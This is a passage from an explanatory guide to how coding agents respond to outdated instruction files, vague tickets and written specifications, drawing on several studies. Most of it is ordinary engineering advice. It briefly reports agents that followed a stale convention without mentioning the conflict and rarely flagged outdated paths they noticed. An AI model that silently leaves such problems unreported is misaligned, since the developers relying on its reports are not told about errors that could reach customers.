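Claude Code never received that error because the agent had sent the output through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines of a text. Agents often do this to save context. When a shell chains two programs this way, it normally reports only whether the last one succeeded. `tail` had succeeded, so the harness recorded the test run as a success. The printed text did show that no tests had run, and after two more attempts the agent ran the right ones. With the corrected line the check took one call,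 and with no line it took two.

In pyflow, at least one call ran no tests in 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, and the harness marked none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first test run after the fix ran no tests, which never happened with the corrected line. Haiku often discarded the error text as well, so the output didn't show what had gone wrong either. Most agents still caught the problem, and 76 of the 78 runs that used the old folder later ran real tests.

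### When agents take the wrong path

| Stale line | Runs that used the old path: line stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Most of the difference between the stale lines comes from the task. Every bug fix in pyflow ends with running the tests, so every agent needed the test command. In aghub, 39 of 40 runs went to the old folder when the bug report named only a general area, compared with 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. Of those 16, 12 were Sonnet runs that searched the old folder even though the report gave the function's current module. In cog, none of the tasks needed the file that the stale line named, and no agent looked for it.

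The stale lines did not affect whether agents fixed the bugs. They fixed 242 of 244 with the stale lines, 240 of 244 with the corrected ones and 242 of 244 with the lines removed. The only measurable difference in effort was on pyflow, where Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. That result is exploratory and would not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

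Removing an outdated line helped less than correcting it. Without the test command, Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In a quarter of the aghub runs, agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code, although no file mentioned it any longer.

Deletion is even riskier when the code does not contain the missing fact. Mohammadi and colleagues removed every fact that a set of artificial tasks depended on and counted how often agents reported that they could not continue. Claude Opus did so in all eight runs, Sonnet in two of eight, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI in none. In the other runs, agents typically guessed the missing values and wrote wrong code. So deleting a stale line is better than keeping it, as the experiment with written standards also showed, but replacing it with the correct fact is better still if the team knows it.

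### The cost as interest on a debt

Mehtiyev and colleagues describe a stale line as a debt. The principal is the one-line edit that would correct it, and the interest is the extra work in every session until somebody makes that edit. Over any period the interest is

runs × share of runs that use the line × extra calls per use

Suppose the bookshop's CLAUDE.md names the old folder for the order tests, and agents complete ten tasks each working day that end by running those tests. If the line stays wrong for 59 days, the median age of Ghimire and Damian's unfixed paths, there would be about 420 runs. Almost all of them would use the line and make two extra calls, adding about 840 calls. Sonnet's pyflow runs also used about 43,000 more tokens per run with the stale command, which would add about 18 million tokens. This total is less certain because the difference was not statistically significant.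 Most of those tokens are also earlier text that the harness resends, which providers bill at a much lower rate.

The sum is small for a company, but large compared with the cost of a one-minute edit. A stale line like the one in cog would cost nothing over the same 420 runs, because none of them would use it. A team with little time should therefore start with the commands that most tasks use, such as those for building and testing.

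Agents do not correct outdated instructions on their own. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 found the current one, usually by searching the repository. Only 21 mentioned the problem in their final reply, and none proposed correcting the line. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone is reasonable for an agent whose task is to fix a bug, and some of Haiku's replies gave that reason for leaving other outdated passages unchanged. But the next session then starts with the same wrong line. The bookshop could ask agents to report any path or command in CLAUDE.md that fails. Agents given Xu and Wu's sentence, which also asks for a report, provided one in every run.

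### Errors that the repository exposes, and errors that it does not

When documentation gives a wrong path, a program can detect the error because the folder is missing or the command fails. The agent can then search for the right location. Nobody has to decide whether the instruction or the code is correct, because a folder that does not exist cannot be the intended one. A stale path therefore creates extra work for the agent but rarely makes the result incorrect.

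A wrong convention produces no such signal. Both `print` and logging run without error, and code that follows the outdated rule can pass every test. In 60 of Codex CLI's 80 runs without the extra sentence, the agent followed the file, left the existing code alone and never mentioned a conflict. If the bookshop's CLAUDE.md gives amounts in pounds, but the code has since switched to whole pence, an agent might write a cancel function that sends 20 to the payment company for a £20 order, and the customer would receive 20p. Unless an existing test covers refunds, the error may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

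A stale convention also takes more work to fix the longer it stays in the documentation. A stale test command wastes two calls per run but leaves nothing behind, so after a year it still takes one edit to fix. Every session that follows a stale convention adds code that somebody later has to change and that other agents can copy. The new code also weakens Xu and Wu's remedy, because "follow the existing code" gives a clear answer only while the existing code is consistent, as it was in all 40 of their projects.

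### Misleading comments in the code

Comments in source code can also go stale. A comment sits next to the code it describes, so a reader can compare the two, and an agent receives both as tool output. If Xu and Wu's explanation is right, a stale comment should influence the agent less than a stale line in CLAUDE.md. Experiments on comments have so far used models that answer once, without tools, so they give only indirect evidence about agents.

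*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) trained two small models, CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder, to repair Java methods. A repair counted only if it matched the developers' fix exactly, which keeps all the percentages low. CodeT5+ repaired 3.26% of the methods when neither its training data nor its test cases contained comments, and 9.80% when both did. But a language model had written those comments from the repaired methods, so some of them may have revealed the fix.

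The researchers then generated comments from the faulty versions. Like outdated comments, these describe the wrong behaviour as if it were intended. They did not help, and the 3.26% fell slightly to 2.92%. In one case, good comments had led a model to a wrong repair, and deleting a single misleading clause produced the right one.

*Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) tests more recent models. It gave a weaker model comments written by a stronger one while the weaker model solved programming problems. Correct comments raised the weaker model's success rate by 17.2% on average. Comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8%, but comments that looked like the correct ones and described a wrong solution left it unchanged. This suggests that models can disregard some wrong explanations when they have the problem statement. An agent in an old codebase often has no such statement, and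 the comment may be the only description of what a function is for.

### Detecting drift before an agent does

Missing paths are the easiest errors to find. Treude and Baltes's procedure needs only Git's search command, and a team can run it in continuous integration. The *agentslint* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes a ready-made checker for instruction files that reports missing paths, broken links and commands that no longer exist, with the line number of each.

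Such checkers raise many false alarms, so blocking merges whenever one flags a problem would annoy developers. A warning with a list of known exceptions is more sensible at first. It should appear on pull requests that move or delete a file, since teams make most of their stale-path fixes then.

Mehtiyev and colleagues propose further safeguards, none of them tested yet. A harness could flag missing paths when it loads an instruction file. Turning on the shell option `pipefail`, which makes a chain of programs fail if any of them fails, would stop `tail` from hiding the error from pytest. An agent could also treat "no tests ran" as a failure.

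Longer documents need a different approach, because a description of a whole subsystem can become wrong even if everything it names still exists. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer game with Claude Code and 34 specification documents. Outdated specifications misled the agents at least twice. At the start of each session, a script now compares recent commits with a list of the source files each specification covers. If those files changed but the specification didn't, the script adds a warning to the agent's context. The warning shows only that a specification may be out of date, so someone still has to read it. The mechanism is simple enough to copy, but the paper covers a single developer's project and has no comparison.

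Statements about behaviour are harder to check because you have to run the code. *CASCADE* (2026) gives the example of a function whose description said it ignored case when comparing text, although the code was case-sensitive. The paper's system generates tests from the documentation and runs them, so a false description shows up as a failing test.

Automatic checks that replace written conventions also protect against drift. The bookshop's rule about whole pence can go out of date unnoticed if it exists only as a sentence. With a type check enforcing it, a programmer who changes how the shop stores money gets an error the same day and has to update the check before merging. When someone edits the instruction file, Sharma's tool keeps the checks consistent with it by regenerating only those whose instructions have changed. When the code changes instead, a rule that suddenly fails in every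 module is probably out of date.

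## What must a ticket say for an agent to build the right thing?

A ticket describes a single change, unlike an instruction file, which covers every task in a project. In an unattended run, the ticket is often the agent's only description of that change. The bookshop's ticket, "Customers should be able to cancel an order from their order page", leaves at least six decisions to whoever does the work.

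| Decision | Changes the ticket permits | What the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Until packing, until shipping, or at any time | Until packing |
| The order afterwards | Delete it, mark it "voided", or invent a state called "cancelled" | Mark it "voided" |
| Money | No refund, a direct refund, or a refund through the queue | Through the queue |
| Extent | The whole order, or single items too | The whole order |
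| A double click | One refund or two | One refund |
| Access | Any logged-in customer, or only the one who placed the order | Only the one who placed it |

The options combine into 216 different changes (3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2), and the shop wants one of them. A capable agent would rule out many by itself, since no sensible shop pays a refund twice. But it couldn't work out the deadline that way, because the code has separate states for packed and shipped but doesn't show that the warehouse objects to reopening boxes.

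A good ticket closes these gaps. For a bug, it gives both the observed and the expected behaviour, because a description of a crash does not show what the program should have done. It names the relevant code, if the writer knows it, and specifies any interface that other programs depend on, such as a function name or web address. It also sets limits on what the agent may change and lists acceptance criteria. According to *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025), GitHub similarly advises people who assign issues to its Copilot agent to include a clear description, complete acceptance criteria and pointers to the files. It also recommends that developers keep ambiguous or sensitive tasks for themselves.

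### What agents do with a gap

Agents usually guess when a ticket leaves something out. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each issue, following instructions to leave out the information an agent would need to solve it. Agents then worked from the full issue, the short version, or the short version plus a simulated user who had the full issue and answered questions.

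All six models solved more tasks when they could ask questions, up to 74% more, but none did as well as with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. However, these agents asked questions because the prompt required it, and without such a prompt they almost never did.

A separate test checked whether agents could tell which issues needed questions. Each agent received either a full or a shortened issue and was allowed to ask questions. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about only 18%, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full issues. Given the same prompt, Llama asked about 93% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked with either prompt.

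In one run, Qwen instead filled the gap from its training. The shortened issue concerned two-digit years in web dates but omitted the correct rule for reading them. Qwen recalled internet standards, decided that the existing cut-off of 70 was arbitrary and wrote a replacement, which turned out to be right. Guessing works when the missing fact is public knowledge, but facts about the bookshop's warehouse are not public.

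All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and the shortened issues gave less information than most real tickets, which tend to keep a code snippet or an error message. In Mohammadi and colleagues' small test of somewhat newer agents, whether an agent reported a missing fact or guessed still depended heavily on the model.

### Which missing facts cost the most

To find out what a ticket writer should include first, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) compared kinds of missing information in *Asking What Matters*. They sorted the gaps in 112 SWE-bench issues into six categories, using comments from experts who had marked the issues as badly underspecified. GPT-5 then rewrote issues to remove one to three categories of information. An agent running the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7% of 700 rewritten issues without asking any questions, compared with 43.8% when it had the full versions.

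The researchers divided the blame among the categories using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors. In an invented example, an agent fixes a bug 20% of the time from a bare ticket and 50% of the time when the ticket includes the error message, the expected behaviour and the software version. Shapley values divide the 30-point gain among those three items.

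With one item added to the bare ticket, the agent succeeds 32% of the time for the error message, 26% for the expected behaviour and 20% for the version. With two items, it succeeds 44% of the time for the error message and expected behaviour, 38% for the error message and version, and 26% for the expected behaviour and version. The version therefore adds nothing on its own but 6 points when the ticket already has the error message. Because an item's contribution depends on what the ticket already contains, the method adds the items in every possible order and averages each item's gains.

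| Order of adding | Error message | Expected behaviour | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, expected, version | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Error, version, expected | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Expected, error, version | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected, version, error | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Version, error, expected | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Version, expected, error | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 18 | 9 | 3 |

The averages add up to the full 30 points. In the real study, the researchers trained a model to predict success from which categories were present and calculated the values from its predictions. The last column below gives each category's share of the total.

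| Category | Example of a gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | No stack trace (the list of calls that led to a crash) | 34% |
| Implementation details | Unclear which function to change, or how | 18% |
| Version and environment | No version number for a library | 16% |
| Reproduction steps | No command that triggers the bug | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | No statement of the correct result | 11% |
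| External references | A link the agent cannot open | 7% |

The ranking is only a trend, because the categories' uncertainty ranges overlap, and it comes from bug reports. A stack trace often names the faulty file, and the expected behaviour of a crashing function may be obvious. The request for the bookshop's cancel button has no error message and consists almost entirely of expected behaviour, so a ticket for a new feature probably needs a different ranking.

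How often each gap occurs is also uncertain. The paper's table shows error information missing from 65% of the 112 issues and expected behaviour missing from 33%, but its text swaps the two figures.

### Questions that people can answer

An agent that notices a gap still has to ask something the user knows. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not. The answerable questions mostly asked for things a user can see or do, such as reporting the Python version or running the tests and sharing the output. Questions about the order in which internal components run, or the effect of a hypothetical redesign, went unanswered. Real users may know more than they wrote in the issue, so this measure is somewhat strict.

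Asking more questions did not reliably help, because the share of answerable ones fell as the number rose. The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were new, specific to the issue, answerable and aimed at the categories with the largest shares. On 250 shortened issues, the agent solved:

- 22.4% with no questions;
- 35.6% after an average of 5.1 questions from GPT-5;
- 36.8% after an average of 3.0 questions from CLARITI;
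- 41.6% with the full issue.

The two question-asking models differ by 1.2 points, or three tasks, so CLARITI's advantage is that it bothers the user less. Still, only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable. With a version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved just 24.4% of tasks, little better than without asking.

Agents also ask better questions when they read the code first. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the repository and then asked roughly four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder asked six immediately, including some that the code would have answered, and gained only slightly more information than Claude.

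### Late-2026 models with an incomplete brief

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on whole projects. Its 100 tasks come from freelance jobs on Upwork for which clients paid at least $4,000 each. Several of the researchers work at Upwork. The agent starts each task with an incomplete request, questions a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, for as long as it chooses, and then has to build the software without further contact.

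The researchers copy the conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, and the task counts as solved only if every acceptance test passes. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, with 512 questions across the 100 tasks. This distinguishes an agent that misunderstood the client from one that understood but made a programming mistake.

| Model | Tasks solved | Score on questions about requirements |
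|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

Each figure for tasks solved has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so it is hard to tell whether neighbouring rows really differ. The share of tasks solved also looks low because a task has about five requirements and the agent must meet all of them. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements.

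Li and colleagues then gave two of the cheaper models different amounts of information. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 6% of the tasks without any contact with the client, 49% after asking its own questions, and 75% with the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash solved 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. With the complete requirements, Luna did at least as well as GPT-6 Astra, which had to ask questions and cost about fifty times as much per task as Luna in the standard setup.

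Agents did worse partly because they stopped asking questions too early. They could ask as many as they wanted, but on average the models ended the conversation with only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements in full. They also misunderstood some of what they heard, later giving wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements the client had fully explained. Even when a model understood a requirement, its code did not always follow it. In one task, Luna correctly stated that malformed data should cause an error, then wrote a program that converted the malformed data into a valid empty list.

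Agents in SWE-Clar were instructed to clarify critical details, so the experiment does not show whether late-2026 models would ask questions without that instruction. A team that wants agents to ask questions should say so in the ticket or the instruction file.

### Questions before the code

In a variant of SWE-Clar, the two cheaper models solved far fewer tasks when they could keep questioning the client while they wrote the software. Luna's share of solved tasks fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also scored worse on questions about the requirements, so Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

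A different experiment found that agents did better when they received the requirements gradually. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 59% of 61 tasks with the whole specification at the start, 69% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 72% when it also received corrections. Kimi K3 completed 39%, 54% and 71% under the same conditions. The two results are consistent if agents have trouble working out what to ask during the work, rather than trouble taking in new information. In that case the bookshop could split a large change into several tickets, as long as each ticket includes the answers needed for its part of the work.

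The answers should also end up in the ticket's description. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents build software projects from vague requests. Even when they attached every answer the simulated user could have given, four of the six models did worse than with a single coherent document. A ticket followed by thirty comments resembles a vague request with answers attached, so somebody should rewrite the description once the discussion is over.

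### Does the wording matter?

Most evidence on how people phrase tickets is correlational. Sayagh examined 3,180 pull requests that Copilot opened in response to GitHub issues. GPT-5-mini scored every issue on 32 criteria, such as whether it was small enough for one change and whether it named the affected files. Merged pull requests tended to come from shorter, well-scoped issues that pointed to relevant code and suggested an approach. Pull requests for issues that depended on outside services or special configuration were merged less often.

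These patterns may reflect the tasks more than the writing. A small task gets a short ticket and its code is easy to merge, so shortening the ticket for a large feature may not make that feature's code easier to merge. A task that involves an outside service is hard however well someone describes it.

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) trained models across 45,769 tasks to predict whether an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B would solve a task in at least one of several attempts. Models given measurements of the human fix and the repository, such as how scattered the edits were, reached an AUC of 0.861 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Measurements of the issue's wording alone gave 0.599, and adding them to the others raised the AUC only to 0.863.

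Wording mattered most for tasks of medium difficulty. A wording feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70.3% of these tasks, compared with 26.8% of the easiest and 6.8% of the hardest. That makes sense, because an agent will solve an easy task even if the ticket is badly written, and a clear ticket won't be enough for it to solve a very hard one.

The wording features measure sentence structure, such as how many nouns a pronoun could refer to. In "When a customer cancels an order with a gift card, remove it", for example, "it" could be the order or the card, and the card could be the means of payment or an item in the basket. The features do not measure whether the ticket contains the necessary facts, so the result is not evidence against writing detailed tickets.

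### Problems that nobody put in the ticket

Even a careful ticket writer overlooks cases. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested whether agents catch what the writer missed. Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. The first change in each pair completed its task but introduced a defect, and the second fixed it a median of 88 days later. The agents received only the first task.

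In one pair, a contributor to the testing tool pytest changed how it recognises virtual environments, the private folders where Python projects keep their installed packages. The new code looked for Python's standard marker file. Reviewers approved it, and 23 days later users found that pytest was running tests from inside installed packages. Environments made with the package manager conda did not have the marker file, so pytest did not recognise them.

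Eleven models solved the stated task 60.7% of the time on average, but they solved it and also avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both 24.5% of the time. Part of this gap comes from how the tasks were selected, because the benchmark contains only defects that the original programmer and the reviewers missed. Those programmers would therefore score zero on doing both.

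Five of the models also tried to repair the defect, given the faulty code and a description of the problem. They succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 19.9% when they had to foresee the defect. The comparison favours repair because they solved the original task only about 75% of the time, which capped their foresight score. But that cap is far too high to explain the gap, which suggests that the models could write the fix but had not anticipated the defect.

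Patel and colleagues tried two general remedies, prompting the agent to consider edge cases and having it review its own work afterward. The table shows the share of tasks solved, then the share solved without the later defect.

| Model | No remedy | Prompt about edge cases | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84%, 18% | 83%, 32% | 70%, 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78%, 25% | 75%, 33% | 68%, 36% |
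| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60%, 17% | 45%, 14% | 57%, 18% |

The prompt helped the two stronger models with little downside, but it made Sonnet 5 perform worse. In a task from the web library aiohttp, the prompt led Opus 5 to foresee the defect, but the model also made extra clean-up changes that broke the original feature. Naming the particular case is safer when the writer knows it. The pytest contributor, for example, could quickly have added "Some of our users have conda environments."

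### Do stronger models need less detail?

As models get better at searching, they seem to need less help with facts they can find themselves, such as which files are relevant. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of tasks when it had asked for and received the location of the relevant files, and 37.9% otherwise. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67.2% and 60.8%. The models chose when to ask, so the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways.

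Frontier models are somewhat better than low-cost models at guessing what people want. *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers general office work rather than programming, recorded a deduction when a model missed a need the user had not stated. Frontier models had 16.5 such deductions per 100 graded components, and low-cost models had 22.3.

Late-2026 agents rarely fail on a task of ordinary size when its description is complete. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, wrote detailed specifications of about 600 words each for changes to 140 Python projects. Ten agents completed 95% of the changes on average when given one at a time. With so few programming errors left, gaps in the ticket probably account for a growing share of failures.

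Even a very capable model can't discover a decision that exists only in somebody's head. It can learn from the code that the shop calls a cancelled order "voided", and it can work out that a double click should not charge the customer twice, but it can't work out the warehouse manager's objection. The details worth writing in a ticket are therefore the choices that reasonable shops would make differently.

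### The cancellation ticket, rewritten

> Customers can cancel their own order until the warehouse packs it
>
> Customers now have to email us to cancel. Add a "Cancel order" button to the order page.
>
> Show the button only while an order is placed or paid, because the warehouse cannot reopen a packed box.
>
> Cancelling applies to the whole order and sets its state to `voided`. Keep the order in the customer's history. If the customer has paid, refund the full amount with `queue_refund(order)`.
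>
> The button calls `POST /orders/{id}/cancel`, which the mobile app will also use. The server must check the owner and the state itself, because the warehouse may pack the order while the page is open.
>
> Do not add cancellation of single items or change how returns work.
>
> The work is done when tests show that:
> - a placed order becomes voided with no refund, and a paid order becomes voided with one full refund;
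> - a packed or shipped order stays as it is, and the customer sees "We have already packed this order";
> - nobody can cancel another customer's order;
> - sending the request twice produces one refund and one entry in the audit log.

This version settles all six decisions in the first table, which rules out the other 215 combinations. It leaves the button's position and the structure of the code to the agent because the shop would accept any sensible choice. The one-sentence reason about the packed box helps the agent with cases the ticket does not mention. If the warehouse later adds a "gift-wrapped" state, the agent can use that reason to work out that cancelling should stop there too.

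The ticket can leave out the refund queue and the audit log if CLAUDE.md already covers them. It must still state the deadline, the full refund and the exclusion of single items, because these apply only to this change.

The team can also look for remaining gaps before coding starts. Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt each of their specifications without seeing the tests, then checked the unsolved ones for behaviour that the tests required but the text omitted. The bookshop's developer could ask an agent to read the ticket and the code and list every decision it would have to make by itself. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works on ordinary tickets, but it takes a few minutes, and the developer can answer each item in the ticket or decide that any choice will do.

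## Do specifications and plans written before the code improve the result?

The cancellation ticket fits on one screen. A larger feature, such as letting the bookshop's customers buy and spend gift cards, affects payments, refunds and the accounts, and involves too many decisions to fit easily in a ticket. For features this large, many teams have an agent draft a specification, which a person corrects and approves. The agent then turns the specification into a plan and a task list before writing the code. This practice is called spec-driven development, although Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, found that people were still using the name in different ways.

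Experiments so far suggest that a specification helps when it adds requirements the agent would otherwise lack. The gain is smaller when the model expands the same request into a longer document, and extra thinking explains much of that gain.

### The steps in GitHub's Spec Kit

Spec Kit is an open-source toolkit that adds a series of commands to a coding agent. According to GitHub's overview, each phase produces a Markdown file that the next phase reads. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* gives the example of adding an export to an existing orders page so that users can open their orders in a spreadsheet.

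1. `/speckit.constitution` records principles for the whole project, such as a rollback plan for every database migration. GitHub recommends including only rules that already hold or that the team has agreed to adopt.
2. `/speckit.specify` turns a short request into `spec.md`. In the example, the developer asks for the export, limits it to the rows the signed-in user can see, and rules out changes to the data that other programs receive.
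3. `/speckit.clarify` settles behaviour that the request left uncertain.
4. `/speckit.plan` produces the technical design. The developer checks that it reuses the project's existing architecture, libraries and test conventions.
5. `/speckit.tasks` divides the plan into tasks, and `/speckit.analyze` checks that the documents agree with each other.
6. `/speckit.implement` carries out the tasks. The developer reviews the code and any changes to the documents together.
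7. `/speckit.converge` looks for remaining gaps. If it adds tasks, the developer repeats the last two steps.

For small features, GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* leaves out the constitution, clarification and consistency check. *Spec-driven development with AI*, the GitHub post that launched the toolkit, most emphasizes the pauses between phases, when a person checks for omissions before the agent continues.

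### Discarding the specification or maintaining it

After the release, the team has to decide whether to keep `spec.md` up to date. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes two relevant approaches. In spec-first work, the specification guides the initial build and may then go out of date, which suits prototypes and one-off features. In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the specification current for as long as it maintains the code. Spec Kit supports both and leaves the choice to the team.

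Some companies argue for maintaining prompts and specifications as the code changes. Zhang (2026), in *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)*, describes how the internal IT organisation at the consultancy Thoughtworks keeps its prompts in version control alongside the code. Engineers at the insurer GEICO want every change to go through the specification first, but GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* calls this the hardest discipline to sustain.

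Few teams seem to sustain spec-driven development, judging by public repositories. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 470,795 specification files from GitHub, 92% of them first committed in 2026, and closely examined 266 active and popular repositories. In these, 81.5% of the files had a single recorded commit. That figure overstates how often teams neglect their specifications, because the histories lose earlier commits when a file moves, and OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, moves each completed change's specification into an archive.

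### The case for planning first

The main argument for writing a plan first is that errors are easy to correct at that stage. Suppose the gift-card specification sends refunds to the customer's bank card even when the customer paid with a gift card. A reviewer who notices can fix the error by changing one sentence. Once the agent has built the feature, the same error may be in the payment code, the tests and the customer emails.

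A plan also lets a new session start from a short approved document instead of a long conversation full of searches and abandoned attempts. Starting fresh probably adds little by itself, since Jin and colleagues' agents did about equally well in new and continued conversations. Any gain would have to come from the decisions recorded in the document.

Writing a specification can also show the writer what is still undecided. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, some of whom found that drafting a specification with an agent clarified their own intentions. One practitioner reads each draft to see whether it describes what they actually want.

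Dex Horthy's company HumanLayer developed a well-known version of the method. *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2025) presents it as a way to make agents useful in large, established codebases. According to ZenML's *Evolving AI Coding Agent Workflows from Research-Plan-Implement to CRISPY*, sub-agents first search the relevant parts of the codebase and return condensed findings, then a single long prompt produces a detailed plan, and finally an agent carries it out. In the talk *No Vibes Allowed* (2025), Horthy adds human review to these stages so that the team still understands its own code.

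Maio's *Context is the Only Lever* lists HumanLayer's headline results as 35,000 lines of Rust from one seven-hour session, and two features that the project's maintainers had estimated would each take a senior engineer three to five days. This evidence is anecdotal, because nobody built the same features with the same models and no plan. The number of lines also doesn't measure quality.

The company later revised the method because experts who spent up to 70 hours a week with it did well, but engineers on other teams often did not. The planning prompt contained at least 85 instructions, and the research was worse when engineers simply pasted in their ticket. The revised version gives people shorter documents to review and abandons the goal of fully autonomous coding. ZenML reports that productivity rose two- to threefold, but this figure also comes from the company itself.

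### Objections from people who use it

Long documents are a problem when people do not read them. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had another agent review them. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications, though people may have read the documents without commenting. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can enter all three, and a person who reads the specification has the best chance of catching it.

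The second objection is that specifications, like instruction files, can drift from the code. The tools' makers generally recommend describing what the software should do and leaving the technical design to a separate plan. Yet a language model classified 77.6% of 1,000 specifications as containing implementation details. Three quarters of these included specifics such as class names, file paths or library versions, which may change when programmers reorganise the code even if its intended behaviour stays the same. Mohammadi and colleagues' agents followed a written standard even when the code contradicted it, so an old specification left in the repository could mislead a later agent.

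Writing specifications first also wastes effort on small changes. Most practitioners skipped it for bug fixes, scripts and other minor work, and an engineer with an urgent production fault has no time for it. One team on Reddit compared working with and without specifications over several months. The runs with specifications used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team concluded that they "couldn't prove it improved the code". Most interviewees thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this from the improvement in the models over the same period.

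Measurements of existing projects have a similar weakness. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in repositories with the best specifications and 20.4% in those with the worst. A careful team probably writes both better specifications and better code, so this does not show that better specifications lead to better code. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a case in which agents checked a program against its specification and fixed 201 defects before a person ran it. Without a second version built without the workflow, nobody can tell how many of those defects the process prevented or introduced.

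### Rules placed before the task

In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which five recent models each wrote code for 50 backend tasks, such as computing a partial refund or recording a payment. Each model did every task twice, once from the request alone and once with a 267-word text before the request. The text was the same for every task. Dhuri pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before generating any code.

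The text contains rules an experienced engineer would take for granted. For example, code must store money as decimals or whole cents, because ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent an amount like 0.10 exactly, so totals can be slightly wrong. A payment request that arrives twice must take effect only once. Nine small programs then searched the code for violations.

| Model | Faults, request alone | Faults, with the rules |
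|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 30 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 23 |

The reduction is significant for every model. The nine programs look for exactly the faults that the rules prohibit, so some improvement was likely. But Bandit, a security scanner not written for this study, also found fewer serious problems, 11 instead of 53. Sixteen outputs, 14 of them from the condition with the rules, were cut off in transmission, so the checkers could have missed faults in them. Excluding these outputs does not change the conclusion.

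Despite the title, the experiment does not test spec-driven development. The text is the same for all 50 tasks, so it resembles a good CLAUDE.md more than a specification of a feature. Each model answered once without tools, so there was no plan, approval or agent. Dhuri also did not test whether the code worked, which matters because rules can break code. In Dhuri's separate experiment, two conflicting rules did so for Codex CLI.

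The design does not rule out that any 267 words might make a model more careful, or that the rules simply prompt it to think longer. Dhuri planned a follow-up with two controls, a neutral text of the same length and an instruction to reason first, but no results appear to have been published. Two date tasks offer some evidence that the content of the rules matters. Both requests already stressed time zones, and no model made a date fault on either task, with or without the rules.

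### The specification or the thinking?

Garg ran a reasoning control in an earlier study, which InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes. Two strong models wrote single functions under three conditions:

- They wrote the code directly, and 59% of the results passed.
- They reasoned about unusual cases first but wrote no specification, and 95% passed.
- They wrote a specification first, and 92% passed.

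The specification therefore did no better than thinking. Late-2026 agents usually reason before they write code, so they probably already get most of this gain on easy tasks.

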